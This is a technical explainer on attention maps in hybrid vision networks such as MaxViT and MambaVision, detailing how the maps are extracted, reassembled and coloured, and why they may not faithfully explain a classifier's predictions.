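# Attention maps in hybrid vision networks, and whether they explain predictions

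## How attention works in a hybrid vision network

An attention map is a heatmap showing how much weight one part of a neural network gave to each region of an image while processing it. The weights come from self-attention, the core operation of the transformer, which researchers first built for text and later adapted to images. A hybrid vision network combines self-attention with another way of passing information between regions, most often convolution or a state-space layer. Anyone with access to the network can extract the weights and draw them, and papers that introduce new hybrids often include such maps to show what the network has learned to recognise. Researchers disagree about whether the maps explain a prediction, a dispute that began with language models. Much of the dispute depends on what a weight connects and what else moves information through the network.

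### From pixels to tokens

The Vision Transformer is the simplest case, because attention is almost its only way of moving information between parts of an image. It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches $P$ pixels on a side, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*). With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is a token, the vector that represents one cell of the grid. Every later layer works only on tokens.

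Self-attention then lets tokens collect information from one another. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length $d$. For token $i$, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d}$. A softmax function turns this row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Those numbers are the attention weights, and token $i$ receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

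$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

If three keys have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a query, softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the vectors' dimension $d$, which would push nearly all the weight onto a single key. Each query's weights sum to 1 even when no key matches it well. The weights set only the proportions in which the value vectors are mixed, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

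A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. It then concatenates their outputs and applies one more linear map. The Base version of the Vision Transformer has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices per image.

The output of a block does not replace the tokens. The network adds it to them:

$$\hat{x} = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{x})).$$

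Norm rescales each vector, and the MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Each block adds its update to a running sum, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. A token keeps its earlier information even when its attention weight on itself is near zero, because the weights apply only to the update that the block adds.

To turn many tokens into one prediction, Dosovitskiy and colleagues placed an extra token, the class token, in front of the sequence. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every picture, but it takes part in attention like the other tokens, and the classifier uses only its final state. In the last block, the class token therefore gets new information from the image only through its row of attention weights in each head.

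Many hybrids have no class token. Instead, they average all the final tokens (global average pooling) and feed the result to a linear classifier. Every final token has equal weight in that average, whatever the attention weights were, and no single row of an attention matrix is the obvious one to use as the map of the prediction.

### Convolution with attention

A convolution replaces the vector in each cell with a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, typically three cells by three. Its weights are fixed after training and are the same at every location and for every image, whereas an attention block computes new weights from each image. Convolutions matter for interpreting attention maps because they move information between cells without this movement appearing in any attention matrix.

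Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a hybrid in which a convolutional network processes the image first and the cells of its output become the tokens. *MobileViT* (Mehta and Rastegari, 2021) combines convolution and attention more closely, in a network small enough for a phone. A MobileViT block applies a 3×3 convolution and then divides the grid into patches of two cells by two. Attention runs separately for each of the four positions in a patch, so a top-left cell exchanges information only with other top-left cells and cannot attend directly to the other three quarters of the grid. This does little harm, because the convolution has already mixed each cell with its neighbours, so the top-left cells together carry information about the whole image. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each head produces four 256×256 attention matrices, and the map for any one cell has values at only a quarter of the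 locations. After the attention step, the block joins the result to its original input and applies another convolution to both.

In *MaxViT* (Tu, Talebi and colleagues, 2022), each block applies a convolution, then attention inside small windows, then attention among tokens spaced at regular intervals across the whole grid. Google's *A Multi-Axis Approach for Vision Transformer and MLP Models* (2022) describes this as splitting full attention into a local form and a sparse global form. Each round of attention adds its own update to the residual stream and has its own MLP. A token therefore has a map of its surrounding window from each head in the first round and a map of regularly spaced tokens across the image from each head in the second, and neither map covers the full grid.

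### Gates that share the name

The convolutional part of a MaxViT block also contains a gate that is called attention. *MaxViT-UNet* (2023), which reuses the block for medical images, lists it as "squeeze-and-excitation" attention. Each cell's vector has many channels. The network averages each channel over the whole image, uses those averages to compute one factor per channel, and multiplies each channel by its factor. The gate has no spatial layout, so it can't be shown as a map over the image.

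*CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a module for convolutional networks. The module has a channel gate and a spatial gate, but no self-attention. The spatial gate takes the average and the maximum over all channels at each location, then runs a 7×7 convolution over the two resulting grids. A sigmoid function turns the output into a factor between 0 and 1 for each location, and the network multiplies the vector there by that factor. Woo and colleagues call the grid of factors a spatial attention map, which can be drawn as a heatmap.

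A spatial gate's map differs from a token-to-token attention matrix. On a 14×14 grid, the gate has 196 numbers, one for each location, while an attention head has 38,416, one for each ordered pair of tokens. The gate scales the features at each location, whereas a head moves content between locations. A gate's factors don't have to sum to a fixed total, so they can all be close to 1 at once. The gate also produces a single map per image, while a head produces a separate map for each query. To visualize what their trained networks focus on, Woo and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a separate technique that relies on gradients of the class score.

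### State-space layers with attention: MambaVision

A state-space layer processes tokens one after another in a fixed order and carries a running summary along the sequence. For token $x_t$, summary $h_t$ and output $y_t$,

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t.$$

In Mamba, a widely used version, the network computes $B$, $C$ and a step size from the tokens themselves, so some tokens change the summary a lot and others hardly at all. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while full attention compares every pair. The layer computes no softmax, so it has no attention weights to extract, although researchers can derive an implicit attention matrix from its scan.

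*MambaVision* (Hatamizadeh and Kautz, 2024) combines convolution, state-space layers and self-attention in one network. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, includes all of these parts. Two convolutions first shrink a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 56-by-56 grid, which then passes through four stages.

| Stage | Grid | Contents | Heads per attention block | Matrix per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56×56 | 1 residual convolution block | none | none |
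| Two | 28×28 | 3 residual convolution blocks | none | none |
| Three | 14×14 | 4 state-space mixers, then 4 attention blocks | 8 | 196×196 |
| Four | 7×7 | 2 state-space mixers, then 2 attention blocks | 16 | 49×49 |

A mixer is the part of a block that moves information between tokens. The state-space mixer in MambaVision has two branches, each half the width of the token. Both branches apply a short convolution along the token sequence, but only one then applies the scan. A linear map combines their outputs.

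Hatamizadeh and Kautz chose the order of mixers by testing different orders with the same number of parameters. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, accuracy was 81.5% with attention in the first half of stages three and four, 81.4% or 81.6% when the two kinds of mixer alternated, and 82.3% with attention in the second half. They interpret this as evidence that attention is most useful in the later layers of these stages, where it can restore global context that the scan missed.

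Published descriptions of the network do not fully agree. The appendix to Hatamizadeh and Kautz's paper lists four state-space mixers and four attention blocks for stage four of MambaVision-T. But the configuration file that NVIDIA released on the model-hosting site Hugging Face gives the four stages depths of 1, 3, 8 and 4. The model code there, published with the larger B version, splits a stage with an even number of blocks in half, which gives four of each type in stage three and two of each in stage four. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) intervened on the released network's blocks one by one and also counted six of each type in all. The softmax formula differs too. Hatamizadeh and Kautz define the number under the square root as the number of heads, but the code follows the usual practice of using the width of each head,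 which is 40 in both stages.

Attention runs inside windows of 14 by 14 tokens in stage three and 7 by 7 in stage four. For a 224-pixel image, each window covers the whole grid, so every token has an attention weight for every other token. Larger images need more than one window. At 384 pixels, for example, the code pads the 24 by 24 grid in stage three to 28 by 28 and splits it into four windows. Attention weights then link only tokens in the same window, and the state-space scan also stays inside each window.

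At a resolution of 224 pixels, the four attention blocks of stage three produce 32 matrices, and the two blocks of stage four produce another 32. Each row of each matrix makes a heatmap, so one image gives 7,840 heatmaps. The weights also differ in scale between stages. Evenly spread attention gives each token a weight of about 0.005 in stage three and 0.02 in stage four, so a weight of 0.02 is roughly four times the average in stage three but about average in stage four.

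In MambaVision, the residual stream is continuous only within each stage. Between stages, a 3×3 convolution with stride 2 merges neighbouring tokens into new ones, and no shortcut carries the old tokens past it. The network has no class token. After stage four, it normalises the 49 remaining tokens, averages them and applies a linear classifier.

### Why a token is not a patch of pixels

When a stage-three attention map is laid over a 224-pixel image, each of its 196 cells covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. In a Vision Transformer with patches of that size, each token entering the first attention block contains information only from its own square. In MambaVision-T, a token contains information from an area much larger than its square.

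The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can influence it. Each 3×3 convolution widens the field by twice the current spacing between cells, in pixels, and each convolution that moves two cells at a time doubles that spacing for later layers. The calculation below uses the released configuration, which has one residual block in stage one and three in stage two, with two convolutions in each block.

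| Layers | Spacing on entry (pixels) | Width added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second convolution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Stage one, 2 convolutions | 4 | 16 | 23 |
| Downsampling | 4 | 8 | 31 |
| Stage two, 6 convolutions | 8 | 96 | 127 |
| Downsampling | 8 | 16 | 143 |

A token therefore enters stage three with a theoretical receptive field of 143 × 143 pixels. That is about 80 times the area of its square on the heatmap and, for a token far from the border, about 40% of the whole image.

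The figure is an upper bound because it covers every pixel that can affect the token. Pixels near the centre usually affect it more, since more paths through the stacked convolutions lead from them. The lower bound is 31 pixels, nearly double the width of the square. That is the width of the field that the two opening convolutions and the two downsampling steps would give if the residual blocks passed the stream through unchanged.

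By the time attention begins, each token can draw on an area wider than 143 pixels, because four state-space mixers come first. The code flattens the 14×14 grid row by row and scans it in one direction, so each token can pick up content from every earlier token in the sequence. The short convolution in each mixer also lets in one token from further along. The last token, in the bottom-right corner, can therefore carry information from the entire image before the first attention block. The first token, in the top-left corner, has drawn only on itself and the next four tokens in its row, each with its own wide receptive field.

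If a heatmap shows a bright cell in the sky next to a bird, the weight belongs to the token at that location, but the token may well hold information about the bird. The convolutions alone can bring that information in from about four cells away. An attention map shows the token locations from which the network collected information in one block. In a hybrid, that information can come from parts of the image far from those locations.

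### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who treat a heatmap as an explanation may want it to be faithful, plausible, or both. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap reflects what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whatever the model did. Experiments on the model alone can check only faithfulness. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measures of faithfulness, in which the experimenter covers parts of the image and tracks how far the model's output degrades.

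A classifier can learn to recognise boats by the water around them if nearly every boat in its training photographs was afloat. A heatmap that highlights the hull would then be plausible, because most people would accept it, but unfaithful, because painting out the hull would barely change the probability of "boat". A heatmap that highlights the waves would seem implausible, but it would be faithful, because painting out the waves would make that probability fall sharply. A user who trusted the hull map would be surprised when the classifier failed on a boat in a dry dock.

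The attention maps that Hatamizadeh and Kautz show for MambaVision look very plausible. The heat covers the whole body of an aircraft, the head and tail of a bird, and a person and the object they are holding. Hatamizadeh and Kautz conclude that the model "learns to focus on semantically meaningful regions". They don't report covering those regions, or any others, to see whether the prediction changes, so whether the maps are faithful remains an open question.

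## Drawing the map of one token in one attention block

Drawing a heatmap from an attention block takes six steps. The code captures the queries and keys, computes each head's attention matrix, selects one query, reshapes its row to the grid, enlarges the grid to the image's size and assigns colours. The steps are simple, but several involve choices that change the heatmap, and a hybrid network requires some choices that a plain Vision Transformer doesn't.

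### Getting the weights out

Many current implementations don't return attention weights because they call a fused kernel, a single GPU routine that saves time and memory by computing attention in small pieces without storing the full matrix. *Visualizing attention maps in pre-trained Vision Transformers from Timm*, a tutorial for the timm model library, switches the fused kernel off. Each block then computes the full matrix, which is slower, and the tutorial collects it just after the softmax. The example network has 12 blocks with three heads each, and every head produces a 197×197 matrix, with one row and one column for each of the 196 patches and the class token.

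The researcher can instead leave the kernel unchanged and recompute the weights. A hook, a function that the framework runs whenever a given layer runs, copies the queries and keys, and the researcher repeats the softmax outside the network. If the layer normalises the queries and keys, as timm's attention layer can, the hook must copy them after that step.

The recomputed matrix also has to include everything that the network puts inside the softmax. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, a network that computes attention in small windows, add a learned position bias $B$:

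$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V.$$

*MaxViT* uses the same form. The bias depends only on where the key lies relative to the query, so it is the same for every image. If two keys match a query equally well but their biases differ by 2, the key with the larger bias gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the other. Only a map that includes $B$ shows the weights the network used, but part of its pattern would appear for any image. Averaging the map for one query position over many unrelated images gives a rough idea of how large that part is.

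### Rows and columns

Take a 2×2 grid with token A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. Suppose one head produces these weights:

| Query | Key A | Key B | Key C | Key D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

There are two ways to draw "the attention map of token B" from this table. One uses B's row and the other uses B's column:

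$$\text{row B: }\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{column B: }\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.2\\ 0.7 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row shows where B gets its information, and its brightest cell is D, at the bottom right. The column shows how much each token takes from B. Its brightest cell is C, at the bottom left, which is one of the two darkest cells in the row map.

The two maps also differ in their totals. A row always sums to 1, so more weight on one patch means less on the others, as *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) points out. Column totals can vary. Here, column B sums to 2.0 and column A to 0.4, because most tokens put a lot of weight on B and very little on A.

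A row and a column have the same number of entries, so code that swaps the two indices runs without an error. Written descriptions can contain the same mistake. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive tool for models that process images and text together. The user picks a head and an image patch and gets a heatmap over the words. The paper defines the heatmap's values as the weights on the words' value vectors when the network updates that patch. These weights form a row. However, the worked example describes the heatmap as attention *to* the patch, mainly from the class token and the word "plants", which would be a column. A reader who takes the second description literally gets the direction of the information flow wrong.

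### Choosing a query when there is no class token

In a network with a class token, the map usually shows that token's row of attention weights from the last block. The code drops the first entry, which is the class token's weight on itself, and reshapes the other 196 into a 14×14 grid. These 196 weights sum to less than 1. If the class token puts 0.6 on itself, the heatmap shows how the other 0.4 is divided among the patches, but not that the patches received less than half of the total weight.

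Networks that average their final tokens have no such row, and so no obvious query to plot. Swin is one, according to the survey of designs in *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025), and so are MaxViT and MambaVision. Designers can drop the class token for reasons unrelated to interpretation, such as memory. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compares a class token with average pooling and with attention-based pooling, and finds that all three perform similarly. But the class token lengthened the sequence from 256 tokens to 257 on hardware that pads to multiples of 128, which can increase memory use by up to 50%.

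One substitute is to pick a patch by hand. The resulting map correctly shows where that location got its information in that block. Reading it as a map of the prediction assumes that the chosen token represents the whole network, but MambaVision's classifier uses an equal average of 49 final tokens. The choice of patch can also produce the expected picture by itself. If tokens attend mostly to similar tokens, a query on a bird gives a map of the bird, even if the class score depended on the branch underneath.

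Another substitute is the mean of all rows. For the last attention block of a network with average pooling, there is a real argument for it. Write $A_{ij}$ for the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $v_j$ for the value vector of token $j$. The average update that a head makes to the $N$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}A_{ij}v_j=\sum_{j}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}A_{ij}\right)v_j.$$

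The bracket on the right is the mean of all rows at position $j$, so the mean map gives the exact proportions in which value vectors enter the pooled update. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves for Small and Limited Data Vision* (2026) also describes average pooling as aggregating the attention of all tokens, whereas a class token needs only its own. In the 2×2 example, dividing each column total by four gives a mean map with 0.1 at A, 0.5 at B, 0.125 at C and 0.275 at D. The brightest cell is now B, which was not the brightest in either of the two earlier maps.

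The argument assumes that the network treats all tokens alike after this block. That is only partly true even for the last block, because the MLP changes each token nonlinearly before the tokens are averaged. The assumption is less accurate for earlier blocks, because later layers draw on some tokens much more than on others.

A network can also learn its own query. In *Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) replaced the average pooling of convolutional networks with a single attention layer that has one head. The query is a trainable vector, the keys and values come from the final patch vectors, and the classifier uses the weighted sum. One softmax gives one weight per patch, so there is no block, head or query to choose. Training one query vector per class gives a separate map for each class, but takes more memory and makes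 training harder.

A ResNet-50 with this layer gave coarse maps with artefacts because it shrinks its grid in stages. Touvron and colleagues therefore built PatchConvNet, which keeps a 14×14 grid throughout for a 224-pixel image. They also say that transformers that shrink their grids have attention maps that are harder to interpret, because the last layers have low resolution. This criticism applies to MambaVision, whose last attention blocks work on 7×7 tokens.

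*Augmenting convnets with aggregated attention* (Roy Gosthipaty, 2022) reimplements the layer for small images but also lets the query attend to itself. The code has to discard that weight, so the remaining patch weights no longer sum to 1.

An attention-pooling map relies on the assumption that each patch's vector describes that patch, which PatchConvNet's convolutions undermine by mixing information between neighboring patches. Its 60-block version applies a 3×3 convolution in every block, so after at most 13 blocks each vector can contain information from the entire 14×14 grid. Someone who adds an attention-pooling layer to MambaVision also has to train that layer, and the resulting map describes the modified network's predictions, which may depend on different tokens from the original network's.

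### Putting windows back together

Swin divides its grid into windows of 7×7 tokens and computes attention inside each. On a 14×14 grid, a head therefore yields four 49×49 matrices instead of one 196×196 matrix. To draw the map of one token, the code finds the token's window, reshapes the 49 weights to 7×7 and places them at the window's position in the grid. The other 147 cells have no weight, because the head never compared them with the query. If the plotting code fills them with zeros, they look the same as cells that the head compared with the query and gave almost no weight.

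Every second block shifts the windows by three cells in each direction so that information can cross the old borders. On a 14×14 grid, the shifted borders cut the image into nine pieces of different sizes. To avoid computing nine windows, Liu and colleagues roll the grid, moving the top three rows to the bottom and the left three columns to the right. The rolled grid divides into four full windows, but some of them contain pieces from opposite sides of the image, so a mask blocks attention between those pieces. Anyone who recomputes the weights has to apply the same mask, then roll the grid back before drawing them. If the grid isn't rolled back, the weights for the top-left corner appear at the bottom right.

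The pieces also have different numbers of tokens, which affects brightness. The central piece has 49 and the top-left corner piece has nine, so evenly spread attention gives each token 0.02 in the centre and 0.11 in the corner. On a shared colour scale, the corner looks more than five times as bright even though attention is uniform within each piece.

*MaxViT* needs one kind of reassembly for its windows and another for grid attention, which groups regularly spaced tokens. Both work on groups of 49 tokens, but the distances between tokens change from stage to stage. For a 224-pixel image, the distances are as follows.

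| Stage | Grid | Area of one window (pixels) | Step in grid attention (cells) | Step in grid attention (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56×56 | 28×28 | 8 | 32 |
| Two | 28×28 | 56×56 | 4 | 32 |
| Three | 14×14 | 112×112 | 2 | 32 |
| Four | 7×7 | 224×224 | 1 | 32 |

In stage one, the 49 weights of a grid-attention row belong at every eighth row and column, so only 49 of the map's 3,136 cells have a value. Reshaping the weights into a 7×7 square and stretching it over the image produces what looks like an ordinary coarse heatmap, but it colours tokens that took no part in the computation. Treating the group as a normal window is also wrong, because it squeezes weights from all over the image into one small patch. Both kinds of attention cover the whole grid only in stage four.

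Even after correct reassembly, the edge of a window can look like the edge of an object, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1 within each window separately. Suppose one window contains only sky and its attention is spread evenly, so that each cell gets 0.02 in the mean map. In the next window, nine cells show a bird and receive 80% of the weight, while the other 40 show sky and get 0.005 each. The map then drops by a factor of four at the border, although the sky is the same on both sides. Smooth enlargement blurs this step into something like a contour. On Swin's 14×14 grid, the unshifted window borders run through the centre of the image, where photographers often place the subject.

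Shifting the photograph by a few patches is a simple way to tell whether an edge in the attention map comes from an object or a window, because an object's edge moves with the photograph while a window's edge stays fixed in the frame. MambaVision's maps can have window edges only when the image is large enough to need several windows. With such images, padding cells can also receive attention weight unless a mask excludes them, and cropping the padding for display hides that weight.

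### Enlarging, averaging and colouring

The last steps in drawing the map affect what a reader concludes from it. Enlarging a 14×14 map to 224×224 pixels turns each number into a square of 256 pixels, and enlarging a 7×7 map to the same size turns each into a square of 1,024. Nearest-neighbour enlargement leaves the squares visible. Bilinear enlargement blends them into smooth shapes, and the curve around a bird's wing may then come from the interpolation, because the network produced no weights at that level of detail.

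Papers often average the heads first, as *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) does before combining the blocks into one map. Suppose a block has two heads and the image is a 2×2 grid of tokens. One head puts 0.85 on the top-left token, the other puts 0.85 on the bottom-right token, and each puts 0.05 everywhere else. The average is 0.45 in both corners, which suggests that a single head attends strongly to both tokens, although neither does.

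Real heads differ in this way. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, computed each head's mean attention distance, which is the average distance from a query to the other tokens, weighted by attention. Within a block, some heads had short distances and others had long ones, and long distances became more common in deeper blocks. They plot a separate heatmap for each head because each projects the tokens into a different space. For these heatmaps they chose a network trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, because it gives better heatmaps. The heatmaps can't explain a class prediction, because DINO doesn't train the network to predict a class.

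Viewing heads separately creates a new risk of selection bias. Aflalo and colleagues added a score that ranks heads by how well their heatmap for a person matches a segmentation mask of that person. In the head they display, the heatmap lines up well with the woman in the picture. The score is useful for finding heads that link a word to a region. But a head selected for matching an outline will produce a plausible map by construction, so the match is not evidence that the model's answer depended on that head.

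The colour scale can hide even more. A common recipe, which *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* also uses, is min-max scaling:

$$m' = \frac{m-\min(m)}{\max(m)-\min(m)}.$$

Scaling sets the smallest weight in each map to 0 and the largest to 1. For example, one image's weights on a 14×14 grid might all lie between 0.0050 and 0.0052, so the head does little more than average the tokens, while another image's weights run from 0.0001 to 0.2. After scaling, both maps span the full range from dark to bright, and the first can look as selective as the second.

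This can happen by default, because the standard plotting function in Python stretches every picture to its own minimum and maximum unless the user sets limits. Neither the timm tutorial nor Roy Gosthipaty's example sets any. Roy Gosthipaty's code draws a new map every five epochs during training, each on its own scale, so readers can't tell from the brightness whether attention became more concentrated. One remedy is to plot all maps on one scale, in multiples of the weight each cell would get if attention were spread evenly, which is 1/196 on a 14×14 grid. The first image would then look almost uniform, with every cell close to 1, while the second would reach about 39.

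### Weighting by the size of the values

A map can be correct in all these respects and still misrepresent what a token received, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), by Kobayashi and colleagues, proposes plotting the length of the weighted vector in place of the weight. If $\alpha$ is the weight and $f(x)$ is the vector that the head makes from token $x$, the quantity is

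$$\lVert \alpha f(x)\rVert.$$

Suppose a query gives one token a weight of 0.9, and that token's vector has length 0.1, so its contribution has length 0.09. Another token gets a weight of only 0.1, but its vector has length 2, so its contribution has length 0.2. The first token is nine times as bright as the second in an ordinary attention map, but the second is more than twice as bright as the first in the value-weighted map. If the first token is on the bird and the second is in the background, the ordinary map would suggest that the head draws more on the bird, while the value-weighted map would suggest that it draws more on the background.

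This takes only a little extra work. A hook has to capture the value vectors too, and the code needs the block's output matrix, which helps turn a value into an update. Kobayashi and colleagues also extend the method to a whole block with several heads. They add up the heads' contributions for each token, then measure the length of the sum. This avoids the plain average over heads, which gives a head with tiny outputs the same weight as one with large outputs.

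Value-weighted maps record what an attention step did better than plain weights do, so there is little reason to prefer plain weights when the values are available. They still fall short of explaining a prediction, because they show the length of each contribution but not its direction. Two contributions of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions cancel out, although both cells are bright in the map. Length also doesn't show whether a contribution raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. In a hybrid, reweighting inside the block cannot undo the mixing by earlier convolutions and scans.

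### How often papers state their choices

Readers can interpret a single-block map only if they know which of these choices produced it. MambaVision-T has 7,840 maps per image if only rows are counted. Including columns doubles that number, while averaging the rows over heads and queries leaves six maps, one per attention block. The caption "attention map of the model" could describe any of these maps.

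The best evidence on how papers report such choices comes from *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of papers that use the gradient-based technique Grad-CAM and its relatives. Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer raises many of the same questions as drawing a plain attention map, including which block to use, how to combine heads and how to map tokens back to a grid. Wall, Wang and colleagues searched for work published since 2021, screened about 550 candidates and read the 175 papers that applied such a method to a transformer-based vision model. They then sorted the papers by what each cited for its method.

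| Basis given for the heatmap | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or a transformer-specific method that the paper says it used | 26 | 15% |
| Transformer-specific work, without saying that the paper used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Wall and colleagues found 13 distinct methods among the 26 better-documented papers. For five of those methods, they still could not tell exactly which internal quantity the heatmap came from.

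To show why this matters, they ran a standard Vision Transformer on a photograph of a terrier and varied the block, the internal quantity and how gradients were used. They also included the class token's plain attention, averaged over heads. By their count, the options allow well over 100 plausible maps for this one network. Some of the maps they drew centred on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more convincing than maps from the last block. An author may therefore try several settings and print the best-looking map in good faith, and a reader cannot tell that the map was selected this way.

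The audit provides limited evidence about hybrids. Its 175 papers come from two conference archives and one journal, and only 10 used a network that combines convolution with transformer blocks. Wall and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM may be easier to justify in such networks, because the convolutional layers still produce the kind of feature map it was designed for. Attention maps are harder to justify there, because windows, missing class tokens and shrinking grids add choices that the standard Vision Transformer in their example didn't have. The audit also covers only what papers report, and a vaguely described heatmap may still have been drawn correctly. But readers can't check that, and 135 of the 175 papers used heatmaps only as pictures, without quantitative analysis.

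## Maps for state-space, linear-attention and gating blocks

A researcher can derive a map for the six state-space mixers in MambaVision-T even though they have no attention weights to extract, because a state-space scan, like attention, computes each output as a weighted sum over tokens. The same is true of linear attention. A gate gives a different kind of map.

### Unrolling the scan

Consider one channel, meaning one entry of every token's vector, and a running summary $h_t$ that is a single number. For input $x_t$ and output $y_t$, the scan computes

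$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t.$$

The factor $a_t$ sets how much of the old summary survives, $b_t$ how much of the new token enters, and $c_t$ how the output reads the summary. Starting from $h_0 = 0$ and substituting each step into the next gives

$$h_3 = a_3a_2b_1x_1 + a_3b_2x_2 + b_3x_3.$$

Each token enters once, through its own $b$, and picks up one factor of $a$ at every later step. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, collected these products into a matrix. The weight that token $i$ takes from token $j$ is

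$$\alpha_{ij} = c_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k\right) b_j \quad \text{for } j \le i,$$

and zero for every token that comes later in the scan. This is the implicit attention matrix. It involves no approximation: multiplying it by the inputs gives exactly the output of the recurrence above.

Suppose there are three tokens, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ throughout and $c_3 = -1$. The summary at the third token is $0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$, so the third row of the matrix is

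$$(-0.25,\ -0.5,\ -1).$$

All three weights are negative and sum to −1.75, which is impossible for a softmax row. In Mamba, $a$ always lies between 0 and 1, so a negative weight has to come from $b$ or $c$. A negative weight doesn't mean that the token counts against the predicted class, because the input $x_j$ can also be negative, and later layers may use a decrease in this channel as evidence for the class.

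The weights also depend on the scan order. If the same image is scanned from the third token to the first, the third token can draw only on itself, so its other two weights become zero and its row becomes (0, 0, −1).

This produces a bias unrelated to the picture when a grid is scanned row by row. In a 14×14 grid, a token's left neighbour is one step back and the token directly above it is 14 steps back. With $a = 0.9$ at every step and equal values of $b$, the left neighbour's weight is proportional to 0.9 and the upper neighbour's to $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$. A horizontal streak in the map may therefore come only from the scan.

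### From hundreds of matrices to one map

Real scans keep several numbers per channel, each with its own decay. Their contributions add up to one matrix per channel, so a block has as many matrices as scanned channels. Ali and colleagues compare a tiny Vision Mamba with 384 channels to a transformer of similar size with three heads. In MambaVision-T, four mixers in stage three scan 160 channels each, and two in stage four scan 320 each. Together they produce 1,280 implicit matrices per image, compared with 64 softmax matrices from the attention blocks.

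There are too many matrices to inspect individually (1,280), so the usual step is to average over channels. This loses more information than averaging over heads, because the weights can be negative. If one channel gives a token a weight of 0.8 and another gives it −0.8, the average is zero, the same as for a token that neither channel used. Taking absolute values first avoids the cancellation but discards the sign. Like averaging over heads, a plain average also ignores how large each channel's inputs are.

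The loss may be tolerable. Ali and colleagues point out that all channels in a block share the quantities behind $b$ and $c$ and differ only in their decay rates and step sizes, so the matrices follow a common pattern. But they don't measure how much the matrices differ across channels in a trained network.

Normalising a row can also distort it. Dividing (−0.25, −0.5, −1) by its sum gives (0.14, 0.29, 0.57), which looks like an ordinary attention row. A row such as (0.5, −0.49) becomes (50, −49), because its sum is close to zero. Ali and colleagues instead apply min-max scaling to absolute values when they plot their matrices, which would turn the three-token row into (0, 0.33, 1) and make the first token appear to contribute nothing. They also warn that some columns that stand out in their scaled plots have little activity in practice.

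### What the scan's matrix leaves out

The scan is only one component of a Mamba block. In the original design, a short convolution and an activation function come before it, and a gate multiplies its output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, wrote all of these as matrices and multiplied them together:

$$H = W\,\alpha\,Z\,M.$$

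Here $M$ contains shifted copies of the convolution's filter, $Z$ is a diagonal matrix for the activation and $W$ is a diagonal matrix for the gate. In a single channel, the gate scales a whole row, so it can switch off an output token without changing the pattern within its row. The convolution changes that pattern by moving weight onto neighbouring tokens. Wolf and colleagues report that the fuller matrix gives better explanations than the scan's matrix alone, for both images and text. That is a good reason to treat the simpler matrix as a map of only the scan rather than the whole block.

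Implementations usually include a term that the 2024 derivation omits. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) gives the scan's output as $y_t = Ch_t + Dx_t$, where $D$ passes the current token directly to the output. MambaVision's pseudocode also includes $D$ and initializes it to 1. In the three-token example, $D = 1$ would change the third token's weight on itself from −1 to 0, turning the brightest cell in the row into the darkest.

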